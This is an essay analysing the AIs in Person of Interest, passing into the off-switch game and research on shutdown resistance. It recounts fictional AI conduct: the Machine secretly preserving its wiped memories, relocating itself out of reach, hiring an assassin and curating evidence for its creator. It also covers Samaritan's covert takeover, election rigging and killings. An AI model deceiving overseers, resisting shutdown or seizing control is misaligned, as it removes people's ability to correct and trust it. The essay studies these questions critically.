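Finch taught the Machine these lessons about other people three years before he decided to wipe its memory, including its memories of him, yet it still remembers the lessons in 2015. TVRage's *If-Then-Else* describes it reviewing its "training protocols and core precepts" during the crisis, so he had presumably stored them in the core code, which the wipe doesn't erase.

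### The choice in "If-Then-Else"

Samaritan manipulates the stock market and threatens to bring down the world economy. Finch, Root, Reese and Fusco enter the basement of the Stock Exchange to install software that will stop it. Samaritan's gunmen are waiting, and the lift the team needs to escape has locked. Shaw is on a subway train, trying to get a security code from an employee of the company that guards the Exchange. Before she can reach him, a passenger named Gary handcuffs himself to the broker who lost his money and reveals a bomb vest.

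The Machine can simulate thousands of plans in a fraction of a second, and the episode shows three of them. In the first, Finch and Root go to the server room while Reese and Fusco try to free the lift. Shaw kills Gary, and the police take her away before she can get the code. Lambert, a Samaritan agent, shoots Finch, who dies in Root's arms. Viewers learn only after his death that they have been watching a simulation.

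The second plan swaps the pairs. Reese pushes Fusco out of the server room, locks the door and types in the code himself. Lambert shoots him, and he dies setting off a grenade. Elsewhere, gunmen kill Root while she is on the phone with Shaw. Reese has apparently saved the market, and Finch and Fusco are still alive, but the Machine rejects this plan too.

In the third, all four stay together. Shaw persuades Gary to switch off the vest by telling him that he is not alone, and she gets the code. The team installs the software and frees the lift, but more gunmen arrive as they return to it. The Machine chooses this plan, although it calculates only a 2.07% chance that everyone will survive.

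In *Person of Interest: If - Then - Else* (2015), Doux Reviews says it expected the characters to match the chess pieces, with Finch as the king, Root as the queen and Fusco perhaps as a pawn. It argues that a Machine that thought this way would have sacrificed Fusco as the most replaceable member of the team. Finch set an early version of the Machine a similar problem in 2001, and it advised a man to abandon his wife for better odds. In this episode, the Machine accepts terrible odds to avoid abandoning anyone.

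The Machine's choice is open to criticism, because a plan with a 2.07% chance of saving everyone has a nearly 98% chance of losing somebody. If abandoning Fusco would have saved the other three for certain, many people would think the Machine should have done it. Finch's lesson rules out sacrificing a person for a better result, even when more people would survive.

The lesson also doesn't make the Machine put its friends first. Crooks and Liars notes that the Machine could have given up on the stock market and concentrated on getting the team out. Instead, it keeps the team in danger to protect strangers whom a crash would ruin, which is the right choice if its friends' lives count for no more than anyone else's.

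When the team carries out the plan, Reese takes a bullet meant for Finch, and Root is wounded. Shaw, who had not reached the Exchange in any of the three simulations, arrives with the explosives from Gary's vest and helps them to the lift, which will not move until someone presses a button across the room. Shaw kisses Root, pushes her back inside and goes to press the button. The others watch the gunmen shoot her as the doors close. She survives, but they do not know it yet. Finch had forbidden the Machine to sacrifice anyone, and Shaw made the decision herself.

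## Do Finch's restrictions work, and was he right to impose them?

By the end of the second season, the Machine has kept the memories Finch tried to erase and has left the building where somebody could have reached its hardware. Finch causes part of this, because he comes to fear the government more than he fears the Machine.

### Ernest Thornhill and his typists

In "Zero Day", the Machine invents a person, Ernest Thornhill, who owns a data-entry company. Finch's team receives Thornhill's number by payphone after Decima's virus has kept the Machine from delivering any for ten days. According to MetaFilter's recap, Thornhill appeared from nowhere six months earlier, opened a bank account with one penny and built it up to $20 million. He has been spending the money on New York payphone companies. His employees have never met him, and they type gibberish from printed sheets into computers all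 day. His only photograph is a composite of three others, and when Finch traces his latest email to a public park, the security cameras show nobody there. Finch realises that the Machine invented Thornhill when he recognises an algorithm he wrote for it.

The gibberish is the Machine's encrypted memory, which it prints before the midnight wipe and the employees type back in the next day. Finch had stopped the program from storing its memories itself, but had not thought to prevent it from paying people to do so. He says he took precautions to keep it from being creative enough to invent a person. The routine presumably survives each wipe because the employees come to work in the morning even if the Machine doesn't remember hiring them.

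Owning the phone companies also gives the Machine some control over which payphone it will use to offer 24 hours of full access when the virus forces it to restart. Finch supposes it needed a human identity to meet the residency rules for buying the companies. Decima notices the purchases and sends a drone to blow up a car rented in Thornhill's name, which puts the driver in hospital. The Machine asks Finch for help by sending him the number of Thornhill, a man who does not exist, because Finch has left it no other way to ask.

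Root has forced Finch to come with her, and they see the office together. She calls the typists an external hard drive and tells him that constantly losing and reloading its memories has crippled the Machine's personality. The Machine has kept its memories but is without them for part of every day.

### Two people with full access

Whoever answers the phone gets the 24 hours of full access that Root calls "God Mode". She intends to be the only one, but Finch secretly splices the telephone line at the New York Public Library so that Reese answers as well. As the Machine restarts, its display shows four lines of binary code that spell out a Latin phrase, translated on MetaFilter as "Who will guard the guards themselves?"

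Within minutes, the Machine is directing gunfire. According to the MetaFilter recap of "God Mode", it gives Reese clock positions, and he turns and shoots a Decima gunman at each one. The first shot surprises him. Root asks for sounds instead of words and uses them to shoot two men through a closed door. Finch had wanted people to make such decisions, but Reese fires before he has seen who is there, so he has no time to decide.

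The Machine still does not do everything Reese asks. When he asks a camera where Finch is, it doesn't answer, so he asks for a car and gets one. The Machine then interrupts his search twice so that he can save a prisoner from two gang members and a newly married couple from a jilted man with a gun. Reese also believes that the Machine's programming prevents it from telling anyone where it is housed. It sends him to a book in Finch's library, and behind the book is a map of three possible sites that Ingram had hidden. Root's access ends when the 24 hours are up, just as she asks for the code to the vault where she expects to find the Machine.

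### The empty vault

Root forces an engineer to open the vault at Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington State, and finds some loose wires and a caretaker at a table. The caretaker says that the official known as Special Counsel telephoned and ordered him to move the Machine. The call actually came from the Machine. His staff shipped it out one node at a time so that it never stopped running, and he doesn't know where the nodes went. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the move took five weeks. The vault is empty only a day after the restart, so the Machine must have begun to leave while the virus was still attacking it.

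Finch tells Root that he set the Machine free with changes he had hidden in the virus, though he admits to Reese that he had only hoped it would be gone. He had realised too late that he had given it to the wrong people. Special Counsel offers him anything he wants if he will recover the Machine or build another. Finch refuses and says the Machine now controls itself and will keep sending numbers if it wants to.

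The Machine does want to send numbers, and they soon reach both the government and Finch, although neither can now force it to send them. Its code is also safer than before, since nobody can alter it without reaching the hardware and nobody knows where the hardware is. But this means Finch can't alter it either. In a third-season episode, a government official tortures Root to get control of the Machine, and it replies through her, "I don't belong to anyone anymore," as quoted in TV Tropes' *Recap*.

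This escape harms other people. The wiki attributes four deaths to numbers that came too late because of the virus, which Decima had built on Finch's code. After Finch's group leaves Hanford, the assassin Hersh shoots the caretaker, his own men and Special Counsel to keep the secret. Finch may well have been right that the government could not be trusted with the Machine, but he had sold it to them and then needed a dangerous way to remove it from their control.

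### What the Machine does without a sense of time

The fifth season removes two more restrictions. The rebuilt Machine is an open system, and it keeps its memories and irrelevant numbers. Finch has sworn not to repeat the mistake of erasing them. According to TVmaze's *SNAFU Recap*, Finch and Reese are putting on masks to steal computer equipment for the Machine when Reese asks how Finch taught it to be good, and Finch says he did it by example.

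At first the Machine cannot interpret what it sees. It mistakes Root for Fusco and Reese for Finch, then gives the team thirty people's numbers at once. Reese breaks into an apartment to stop a school bomber and finds a teenager who phoned in a threat to get out of a maths test. Fusco follows a supposed killer to a theatre and discovers that he is an actor whose character shoots somebody in a play. Most of the others are already dead, and four are fictional characters.

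Finch and Root then make the Machine check them and Reese for context. It reviews the people they have shot and the harm they have caused, and classes all three as threats. It locks Finch and Root inside the subway carriage that houses its servers, and when they try to restart it, it sends painful feedback through Root's cochlear implant. By then it has also hired an assassin, Laurie Granger, to kill Reese, whom it holds responsible for the deaths and disappearances of 62 people.

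These records are accurate, which makes the Machine hard to argue with. When Finch says Root has changed, it plays newer footage of her violence. He apologises and says they have all done the best they could, but this does not persuade it either. When he finally asks it what day it is, he learns that the Machine is experiencing everything it has ever recorded as if it were happening now, including the 42 times he shut down its earlier versions. It therefore believes that Finch is still attacking it and that Reese is still the man he was in the CIA.

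Finch restores the Machine's sense of time by showing it the people the team has saved, one after another, ending with his former fiancée, Grace. Each rescue gives the Machine a date it can attach other events to. Once it can put events in order, it can see that Root and Reese became better people. It recognises Finch as its admin and apologises. But it paid Granger in advance and cannot call her off, so Reese has to overpower her.

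The episode partly supports both Finch and Root. Finch had always worried about what the Machine might do if it reached a false conclusion and nobody could stop it, and here it tries to have a friend killed. But it is acting partly out of fear, caused by its memories of Finch destroying it. Letting it keep its memories is also not enough, because when it doesn't know their order, it has plenty of evidence about people but cannot tell whether they have changed.

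Jeff Blackwell, one of the thirty, killed a man while driving drunk twelve years earlier but has stayed out of trouble since, so Reese dismisses his number as another error. At the end of the episode Samaritan's people recruit Blackwell, and he later kills Root. The Machine judged its friends too harshly because it ignored how they had changed, but Reese wrongly assumed that a reformed man was no longer dangerous.

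### The quarrel over growth and memory

Finch had defended the nightly wipe as a protection for humanity, and Ingram had called it cruel. Doux Reviews' *person of interest bsod* (2016) quotes the Machine's plea, which included the questions "how will I learn from my mistakes?" and "How will I remember you?" The second question probably helped convince Finch that he had to go ahead, because he was worried about the Machine's attachment to him.

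Finch neglected another of Ingram's arguments. TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 01* notes that Ingram predicted a rival AI like Samaritan in 2006, but that Finch did not build the Machine to respond to one. Finch was considering the danger from his own creation. If somebody else was going to build an AI without limits, limiting the Machine would not remove the danger from that AI and might leave nothing able to oppose it.

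Once Samaritan exists, Root argues that the Machine cannot protect anyone while Finch restricts it, and she tells him that he has built something better than human beings. Her argument about defence is more convincing than her faith in the Machine. The Machine would probably lose to Samaritan with the restrictions in place, but that does not make it safe without them. Root trusted the Machine completely before she knew much about it, and in "Zero Day" she was ready to kill Grace for access to it.

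Finch had good reason to impose some restrictions, because many earlier versions of the Machine had tried to trick or kill him. The memory wipe is by far the hardest to defend. He imposed it despite the Machine's plea, and it gave the Machine a reason to deceive him. He learned of the deception only when the Machine sent him Thornhill's number. His refusal to let users question the Machine is easier to defend. During the 24 hours of full access, two well-meaning people almost immediately used it to guide their shooting, and Decima's men had been trying to reach the same telephone.

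Finch changes his mind in stages and never fully adopts Root's position. By freeing the Machine from the government, he accepts that it may protect itself. After the rebuild, he lets it remember, but he still plans to close the system once its numbers are reliable. At the end of "SNAFU" he agrees with Root to leave it open for now, but later closes it again.

Finch's largest change comes in the hundredth episode, "The Day the World Went Away". His number comes up, and TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on Finch’s New Mindset, Root’s Evolution* describes him and Root debating the Machine's limits as she drives him away from Samaritan's agents. Blackwell ambushes the car and kills Root. In police custody, Finch tells an officer that he must choose between his rules and his friends' lives. The Machine then speaks to him in Root's voice, and he asks whether it can get him out. It answers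 that he created it and that it can do anything he wants. It causes chaos at the police station, and he walks free.

Reese realises that the team misread Finch's number as a warning that somebody would attack him, when the Machine was warning them about what he might do. Jonathan Nolan told TV Insider that Finch's philosophy had not been wrong all those years: "it's just that it's challenged." This fits what happens next, because Finch has mainly lifted the limits on what he will ask of the Machine, whereas Root wanted it to be free to choose for itself.

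### A world without the Machine

In ".exe", the second-to-last episode, Finch sets out to release the ICE-9 virus, which will destroy both Samaritan and the Machine, even though he promised in "SNAFU" never to hurt the Machine again. On the way, the Machine asks whether he regrets building it and simulates the lives he and his friends would have led if it had never existed. The wiki gives these simulations an outcome probability of 96.8%.

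TVmaze's *exe Recap* describes a world in which Ingram is alive and Finch is uninjured, but Finch never meets Grace and wishes he had done something more meaningful. Carter is alive and is a lieutenant, while Fusco drinks and has lost his badge. Shaw still kills for the government, and her victims include Henry Peck, the analyst Finch saved in "No Good Deed". Reese comes home in time to save Jessica from her violent husband, but she sees the darkness in him and turns him away, and he kills himself. Finch concludes that this world is different from his own, neither better nor worse.

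The Machine then shows him one more scene, in which Root works for Samaritan and offers to deal with an inconvenient senator. Samaritan would have come into existence anyway, with nothing to oppose it. TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 12* points out that the earlier scenes hinted at this. Crime had fallen while people kept going missing, and Shaw's information was always right even though no Machine existed to supply it.

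By then Finch has broken into the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade and loaded the virus, which needs a spoken password. Samaritan's agents take him to Greer before he can say it. Finch tells Greer that he will not cede control because nobody will ever know whether Samaritan cares about human lives. Greer concludes from this that Finch has never trusted the Machine with the password, so killing Finch will stop the virus. Greer has himself and Finch sealed in a room while Samaritan removes the air, and Greer dies there. Reese and Shaw connect a modem that lets the Machine reach the shielded building, and it sends the door code to Finch's phone.

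Finch gets Reese and Shaw to safety and returns to the computers. Samaritan tells him he will kill his own creation. He hesitates to break his promise, and the Machine tells him that breaking it will fulfil a larger one. It adds that the password has eight letters and that the decision is his. Finch realises the Machine has known the word all along. He says "Dashwood", the family name in *Sense and Sensibility*. A copy of the novel had once held Grace's engagement ring. The Machine could have released the virus itself as soon as the modem was connected, but it waited for him.

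Mark Watches reads this as respect, since the Machine was nearly certain what Finch would do but knew that he had to make the decision himself. That is a fair reading, but the Machine was not neutral, since it chose which lives to simulate and saved the most persuasive scene for last. Finch made the final decision, but he based it on evidence that the Machine had selected and that he could not check.

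### The off-switch game

A simple mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) helps explain when a machine has reason to leave a decision to a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth some amount U to the human, who knows U better than the robot does.

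Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so the robot would do better to switch itself off and get 0. But if it waits for a human who always judges correctly, she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

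Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human judges wrongly at rate e. She then allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off only if e is below 3/7, or about 43%. If she decides by tossing a coin, e is 1/2 and waiting is worth −1.

The robot's own uncertainty matters just as much. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − e) by waiting. Waiting gains it nothing even if the human is perfect, and costs it something if she is not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the general incentive to wait as

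Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. They do not think a robot should always wait. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants, because it will then be less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

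Applying the game to ".exe" is an interpretation. The episode aired in June 2016, some months before the paper appeared, and its situation is partly reversed, because the Machine is considering its own destruction. It could act by speaking the password, stop by leaving the virus unreleased, or wait for Finch to decide. On this reading, the Machine waits because it is unsure whether people would be better off without either AI and thinks Finch may know something about this that it does not.

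The game does not explain the scene completely. Finch is fallible, and he had already been badly wrong about the Machine when he shut off the back door that could have warned Ingram. The Machine also seems fairly sure that releasing the virus is right, so it has little to gain by waiting. If it could predict what he would say, his answer would tell it almost nothing new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their model treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information, but the Machine also has its simulations and years of surveillance. Mark Watches has a better explanation, which is that the Machine may think Finch has a right to decide even if it already knows the answer.

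Researchers have also tested whether real AI models accept being shut down, with mixed results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading models resist in some situations, but considers much of the evidence weak. It cites an experiment in which three leading models stopped resisting once researchers told them exactly how to shut themselves down. The results depend on what counts as resistance. A grading guide in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts pleading to continue and seeking backups or copies, however politely, but not ordinary farewells. By that standard, the Machine resists when it begs Finch not to erase its memories and when it hires typists to restore them, and it accepts shutdown in ".exe". The copy it sends to a satellite in the finale is harder to classify, because that copy is also the only weapon left against Samaritan.

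## What does Samaritan do that the Machine does not?

Samaritan chooses its own goals and decides who is in the way. It is not necessarily more powerful than the Machine. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, Greg Plageman says the Machine might also be able to crash the stock market or end crime for a day, but that its original code was not meant for such things and it might decide against them. Nobody taught Samaritan to hesitate, and the man who switches it on asks it to give the orders.

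### Arthur Claypool's program

Arthur Claypool, who studied at MIT with Finch and Ingram, built Samaritan for the NSA while they were building the Machine. He claims that Samaritan understands what it is watching. Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan* infers that officials would have preferred it to the Machine because they wanted an open system that could target individuals.

On February 24, 2005, Claypool decided that his program was too perfect. He forced it to delete parts of its code, and it spent ten hours repairing itself with evolutionary algorithms, which try many variations of a program and keep the ones that work best. After 360,000 versions it came to life, but the chips of the time were too slow to run it for more than 30 seconds. The government shut down the project the next day, on the pretext of protecting civil liberties.

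In ".exe", Finch says that Claypool was a good man and that Greer must have corrupted his creation. Greer denies it. According to the wiki, if Greer is telling the truth, Samaritan was evil from the start. A simpler explanation may be that Finch spent years testing and teaching the Machine, while Claypool had half a minute with Samaritan.

Claypool secretly kept two backup tapes in a bank. By the third season a brain tumour is destroying his memory, and Finch persuades him to crush the tapes so that nobody can use them to enslave people. According to MetaFilter, the tapes he crushes are fakes. A woman posing as the bank manager has swapped out the real ones and delivers them to Greer, who shoots her.

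Greer's company, Decima, steals generators and a new chip to run Samaritan, then obtains the NSA's New York camera feeds for a 24-hour trial. Within four hours, Samaritan finds several dozen terrorists. It can only watch and follow people at this stage, because Decima lacks the hardware to turn on its reasoning. Greer uses the result to court Senator Ross Garrison, offering to have Decima run Samaritan, pass on what it finds and take the blame for any scandal. Garrison then offers an open system to Control, the official who runs the Machine project, but Manuel Rivera, an adviser to the President, refuses to risk another surveillance scandal.

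### Vigilance and its trial

Greer overcomes this resistance with the help of the privacy group Vigilance, whose leader, Peter Collier, was originally named Peter Brandt. In flashbacks in "A House Divided", FBI agents arrest Peter's brother Jesse without naming the charges. Surveillance photographs show Jesse meeting a man whose cousin belongs to a terrorist group. Jesse was helping the man, a fellow member of Alcoholics Anonymous, stay sober. Jesse kills himself in jail, and a prosecutor tells Peter that innocent people don't do that. Soon afterwards, an unknown sender texts Peter to ask whether he wants to know what really happened.

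According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina*, in 2010 kidnappers leave Peter in a metal storage container with a computer. Through it, someone invites him to lead a fight against those who use surveillance as a weapon, and he accepts.

"Deus Ex Machina", the third-season finale from May 2014, takes place during a blackout that Vigilance caused in New York. Collier puts Finch, Greer, Control, Garrison and Rivera on trial before what he believes is a worldwide audience. He shoots Rivera, and the jury finds Control guilty. Finch prevents her execution by confessing that he built the Machine. He testifies that before the handover it had stopped 54 terrorist attacks and saved an estimated 4,000 lives.

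Greer's men storm the courthouse and take Finch and Collier to a nearby roof. According to MetaFilter, Greer tells Collier that Decima hijacked the broadcast and that Greer started Vigilance. Only one person saw the trial. Greer then restores the city's power, which sets off a bomb in the courthouse basement. The bomb kills Hersh, the government assassin, as he tries to disarm it. Greer shoots Collier. The explosion looks like a terrorist attack by Vigilance, and Garrison gives Samaritan the government's feeds.

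Collier had a good case against mass surveillance. The photographs of his brother Jesse were genuine, but the government drew the wrong conclusion from them, and Jesse had no way to contest it. Greer turned that grievance into a reason for more surveillance. He also recruited Collier years before he had Claypool's tapes, so he seems to have prepared the threat before he had an AI to offer as the remedy.

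### "What are your commands for us?"

When Samaritan comes fully online, it asks Greer for his commands. He replies, "what, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?" The screen displays "Calculating Response". Greer thus declines the authority that Finch has as the Machine's admin, as he had told Finch he would.

Garrison and Control think they have acquired an open system, and they have in the sense that they can ask it questions. But Samaritan can answer their questions without obeying them. It also chooses what to tell them, and they have no other source good enough to check its answers against.

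The wiki lists two standing mandates for Samaritan, to eliminate threats to national security and to eliminate threats to itself. Samaritan interprets both loosely and has other goals that fall under neither. It sorts people into threats, deviants and assets (its human agents). The Machine's two classes both describe a coming crime, whereas Samaritan's deviants are people who depart from social norms. The deviants shown on Samaritan's first night include members of Vigilance, whom Greer's men and the police hunt down and kill with its help.

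Root cannot stop Samaritan, but she plants seven servers in its data centre that make it ignore seven false identities. Four of those identities belong to Finch, Reese, Shaw and Root.

### From puzzles to killings

In "Nautilus", early in the fourth season, Samaritan recruits people through a game. Players solve puzzles without knowing who set them, and the best prove useful. The game runs every 27 days in a different city. One player, a gifted student named Claire Mahoney, helps stop a competing surveillance system from emerging. Samaritan offers her difficult work and a sense of purpose, but she cannot properly consent to a job without knowing what it is or who the employer is.

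Samaritan also reaches people who never play. In "Pretenders" it is setting up technology companies on every continent, and in "Honor Among Thieves" it takes an interest in a tablet computer project that would let it watch and influence many more Americans. A cheap tablet might well help its owner, who would not know that an AI had chosen what to put on it.

Samaritan fixes an election in "Prophets". A pollster named Simon Lee insists that the result cannot be right, so Samaritan tries to have him killed without anyone connecting his death to politics. It finds a mentally unstable man and gets him sacked to bring on a breakdown. The man murders his employers and goes on a killing spree in which Lee is meant to look like a chance victim. Finch saves Lee only by destroying his confidence in his own work, according to TV Tropes. Perez, the candidate who appears to be Samaritan's puppet, is also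 murdered. Even if Samaritan wanted better government, it took away the voters' choice without their knowledge instead of trying to persuade them.

In "M.I.A.", Reese and Root follow Shaw's trail to Maple, a small town in upstate New York where Samaritan is experimenting on human behaviour. A company it controls has brought jobs to the town, but Samaritan also interferes with the residents' lives to see how they react. Plageman had told io9 shortly before that governments already use incentives to change how people behave, and that he was interested in a more intelligent being doing the same according to "what it thought would be better for us". People can at least question a government that tries to influence them, but Maple's residents don't know there is an experiment.

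Samaritan begins an attack on the stock market at the end of "The Cold War" to show what it can do to the whole world rather than one city. The attack ruins the man with the bomb vest before Finch's team stops it in "If-Then-Else". Afterwards, Samaritan tries to turn the fear to its advantage by offering the government its foresight. Person of Interest Wiki's *Cast and Characters* describes Gabriel Hayward, the boy who speaks for Samaritan, asking a man to put Samaritan in touch with the President. The man dismisses him until Gabriel correctly predicts where the market will close and how much the man's own investments will lose.

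"YHWH", the fourth-season finale, reveals the "correction". Control has heard the word and thinks it refers to a terrorist attack. She finds a house with missing propane tanks, discovers that Samaritan has forged a memo in her name, and concludes that Samaritan will bomb the Supreme Court, which is about to hear a case on surveillance. Garrison refuses to believe her or to shut Samaritan down. She holds Greer at gunpoint and sends her agent Grice to clear the building.

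There is no bomb, and the clues were a test of Control's loyalty, which she has failed. TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* quotes Greer's terms for the people Samaritan is removing, including "disruptors, outliers" and the "grit in the gears". Greer's men take Control away and shoot Grice. Elsewhere, a sniper kills the gang leader Dominic and badly wounds his rival Elias, while others die less conspicuously.

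Samaritan tells Finch in the last season that its aim is progress, and that it does not want to wipe out or enslave humanity, only to reshape the world so that people function as efficiently as possible. Killing a gang leader may make a city safer, but Grice was trying to prevent a massacre he had good reason to expect. Control had spent years defending secret surveillance, and Samaritan removed her for checking whether it was telling her the truth.

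### The debate in "The Cold War"

The two AIs argue their positions directly in "The Cold War", from December 2014. To draw the Machine out of hiding, Samaritan takes control of New York for two days. On the first day, the trains run perfectly and the police catch criminals who have long evaded them. Reese arrives to stop Rachel Farrow from murdering her husband and finds Samaritan's agent Lambert telling her that he has already died of an accidental insulin overdose. Samaritan's day without crime therefore includes at least one murder, which it has disguised as an accident.

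The Machine still refuses to meet, so Samaritan causes chaos the next day. It publishes the names of people in witness protection and stops Finch's team from rescuing people. The Machine then agrees to talk, and Root speaks for it in an elementary school with ten-year-old Gabriel, who speaks for Samaritan.

Samaritan argues that people have fought over their beliefs for thousands of years, and that free will is only an excuse for the ideologies that lead them to kill. It claims that people will destroy themselves without structure, and that an AI should provide it because an AI can see far more than any human ruler. TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap* quotes Samaritan's conclusion that people will now need to believe in only one thing: "me. For I am a god."

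According to Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night’s Person Of Interest*, Samaritan says it will not exterminate humanity, because both AIs depend on the information that people generate and would have no purpose without them. This gives Samaritan a reason to keep some people alive, but not to care what their lives are like or whether any particular person survives.

The claim about human violence is hard to dispute, since the Machine finds new people planning murders every day. But courts, laws and elections are also forms of structure, and Samaritan has to show that its secret rule would do less harm than they do. The A.V. Club treats the two days in New York as "a well-crafted argument" for Samaritan's right to win, but they are better evidence of its power. Many of the fugitives can be arrested only once, so one day's results are a poor guide to the following year. Samaritan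 presumably also already knew where some of them were and had left them free until arresting them became useful.

The series never gives a number of lives saved by Samaritan to compare with Finch's own estimate of 4,000. Samaritan's early success in finding terrorists suggests it could save many people, but it also causes the bloodshed of the second day and the stock market crash. In the fifth-season episode "Reassortment", it creates a virus that infects many people and kills several.

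Samaritan's war with the Machine does not fully explain these harms, though a defender could argue that they would end once Samaritan had won. Samaritan carries out the correction when it is close to victory, and kills people who have nothing to do with the Machine. The simulation in ".exe" is stronger evidence against this defence, because people disappear there even though Samaritan has no Machine to fight.

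The Machine replies that the world belongs to human beings and that they should keep their free will. It also claims to have "a moral code", which it says Samaritan lacks. It does not explain why freedom is worth the deaths that Samaritan has just described, and having a moral code does not prove that the code is right. Samaritan says it has seen the code waver, perhaps because the Machine had asked the team to kill a congressman to stop Samaritan. The Machine also cannot mean that people must be free to do anything they like, because it helps to stop murders every week.

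A better argument comes from another of its lines, "there is little difference between Gods and monsters." Samaritan chose to give New Yorkers one safe day and one terrible day, and they could neither vote on its decisions nor appeal them. Even if it ruled kindly for years, nothing would stop it from causing another terrible day when it wanted something. The safety Samaritan offers is therefore much less secure than its crime-free day suggests, though this does not show that freedom always matters more than safety.

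Mark Watches argues that Samaritan cannot truly question how its order harms people, whereas the Machine's moral code lets it consider that harm. The Machine's own position at the end of the meeting is uncomfortable, though, because it admits that it cannot win and is still prepared to let its friends die in the fight. It defends this by saying that they share its belief. They do at least know what they are risking their lives for, which Claire Mahoney did not when she began playing Samaritan's game.

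### Greer's case for an AI ruler

Greer's position comes from his experience of human government. He lived through the bombing of London as a child and later joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. In the 1973 flashbacks of "The Cold War", a colleague is killed during the hunt for a Soviet agent, and Greer discovers that the traitor is their superior, Blackwood. He shoots Blackwood, destroys his own file and disappears. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War* says he concludes that political borders are meaningless and that anyone's loyalty is for sale.

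Greer tells Finch in "A House Divided" that the age of the nation-state is over and that he wants to live under a more just rule. In MetaFilter's summary, he argues that Samaritan will decide by pure logic, cannot be bribed, and has no country or family to favour. Much of the series supports his complaint about the existing system. American officials bomb a ferry terminal to kill Ingram, and a careless reading of surveillance photographs leads to Jesse Brandt's death. The people in *Person of Interest* already live under a secret power that makes fatal mistakes and hides them, and Greer wants to replace it with one that is cleverer and harder to corrupt.

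Greer is sincere. He could have become the most powerful man in the world, but he gives up command of Samaritan at the first opportunity and eventually dies for it. The A.V. Club notes that he compares himself to Michelangelo painting the Sistine Chapel, an artist serving something greater than himself.

Greer's argument fails because an AI can reason honestly and still rule badly. Logic can help it reach a goal but cannot supply the goal, and Greer hands over power before he knows Samaritan's goals. He could have learned from Blackwood's treason that nobody should hold great power unchecked. Instead he uses Vigilance, a deception larger than the one that disgusted him in 1973, to remove every check he can.

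Greer's remaining argument is harder to answer. In an exchange quoted in Patheos' *God and “Person of Interest’s” Harold Finch Seem to Agree*, Finch says that destroying both AIs will let humanity decide its own fate. Greer replies that someone will build another, because "Proliferation is inevitable." Finch says that neither of them can know that. Finch has little evidence on his side, since two old friends from MIT had built such systems independently at the same time. But if more are coming, it matters which kind people build first, and Greer's argument does not show that Samaritan is the right kind.

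### A takeover that most people never notice

Jonathan Nolan told io9 that when people like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn about AI, he likes to ask, "What if it already happened?" He thinks *1984* and similar stories keep readers at a distance because their worlds are so strange. *Person of Interest* takes place in a recognisable New York, where most people go to work as usual while two AIs fight over them.

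Nolan gives a reason why people might not notice. They once blamed gods for storms and have since learned that storms have natural causes. Because they no longer believe that unseen forces control events, they would be slow to suspect one of moving markets, politics and their own lives, provided it was fairly subtle. After the correction, he told TVLine that the most frightening possibility was "a terrifying dystopia, the one you can't see," in which an AI quietly rearranges the lives of people who think, "Things look great!"

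This is plausible for the election and the correction, because each death has an ordinary explanation and nobody outside the conspiracy connects them. It is less plausible for the two days in New York, when millions of people would have noticed something was wrong, even if few guessed the cause. Nolan allows for this by saying Samaritan can be "somewhat overt" when it wants to send a message to those in power.

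The officials who deal with Samaritan know it exists but still misunderstand it. Rhee's *Study on Significance of Artificial Intelligence in TV show, Person of Interest* (2018) identifies blind faith in machines as one of the main things the series warns against, and Garrison is a good example. He has a senator's authority and direct contact with Decima, but he will not believe Control when she brings him evidence. By contrast, Simon Lee realized from his polling figures alone that somebody had stolen the election.

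## When does the Machine itself come close to control?

In "Death Benefit" (April 2014), the Machine gives Finch's team the number of a congressman, and they come to believe that it wants them to kill him. He has not hurt anyone, but he is about to help Samaritan come online. A reviewer at Doux Reviews (2014) had come to trust the Machine deeply and was shocked that it might order a killing over non-violent acts.

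### The congressman in "Death Benefit"

Roger McCourt chairs the House Rules Committee, which can speed up a bill or stop it. He speaks out against government surveillance, so Finch and Reese assume that Decima or Vigilance wants him dead. Reese fires a few shots near McCourt in the street so that he will qualify for Secret Service protection, then takes the place of one of the agents. Reese learns that McCourt is a skilful politician who is sleeping with his aide, and that his wife knows. McCourt will also buy dinner for any homeless person who walks into the restaurant where he is eating.

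Decima's men are watching McCourt too. When they expose Reese as an impostor, he shoots his way out and takes McCourt with him. The team ends up in an empty suburban house with McCourt and a captured Decima agent. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the agent's phone contains orders to protect McCourt, and McCourt has been getting rich on inside stock tips for two weeks. He admits that Decima gave him the tips in return for speeding up the legislation Samaritan needs. He says he would support Decima anyway, because he doesn't trust the government to run such a system.

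Nobody except the team has threatened McCourt, so Reese concludes that McCourt is the victim and that the team is supposed to kill him. He asks Finch whether the Machine would do that, and Finch admits that it might if one death would save a great many lives.

Finch first tries to change McCourt's mind by explaining how Decima could abuse the NSA's feeds and offering him money to stop the legislation, but McCourt refuses. He defends Samaritan by saying that "the people want to be protected, they just don't want to know how," a line quoted in Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit*. Finch had said the same thing to Reese in the first episode.

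### The argument over killing him

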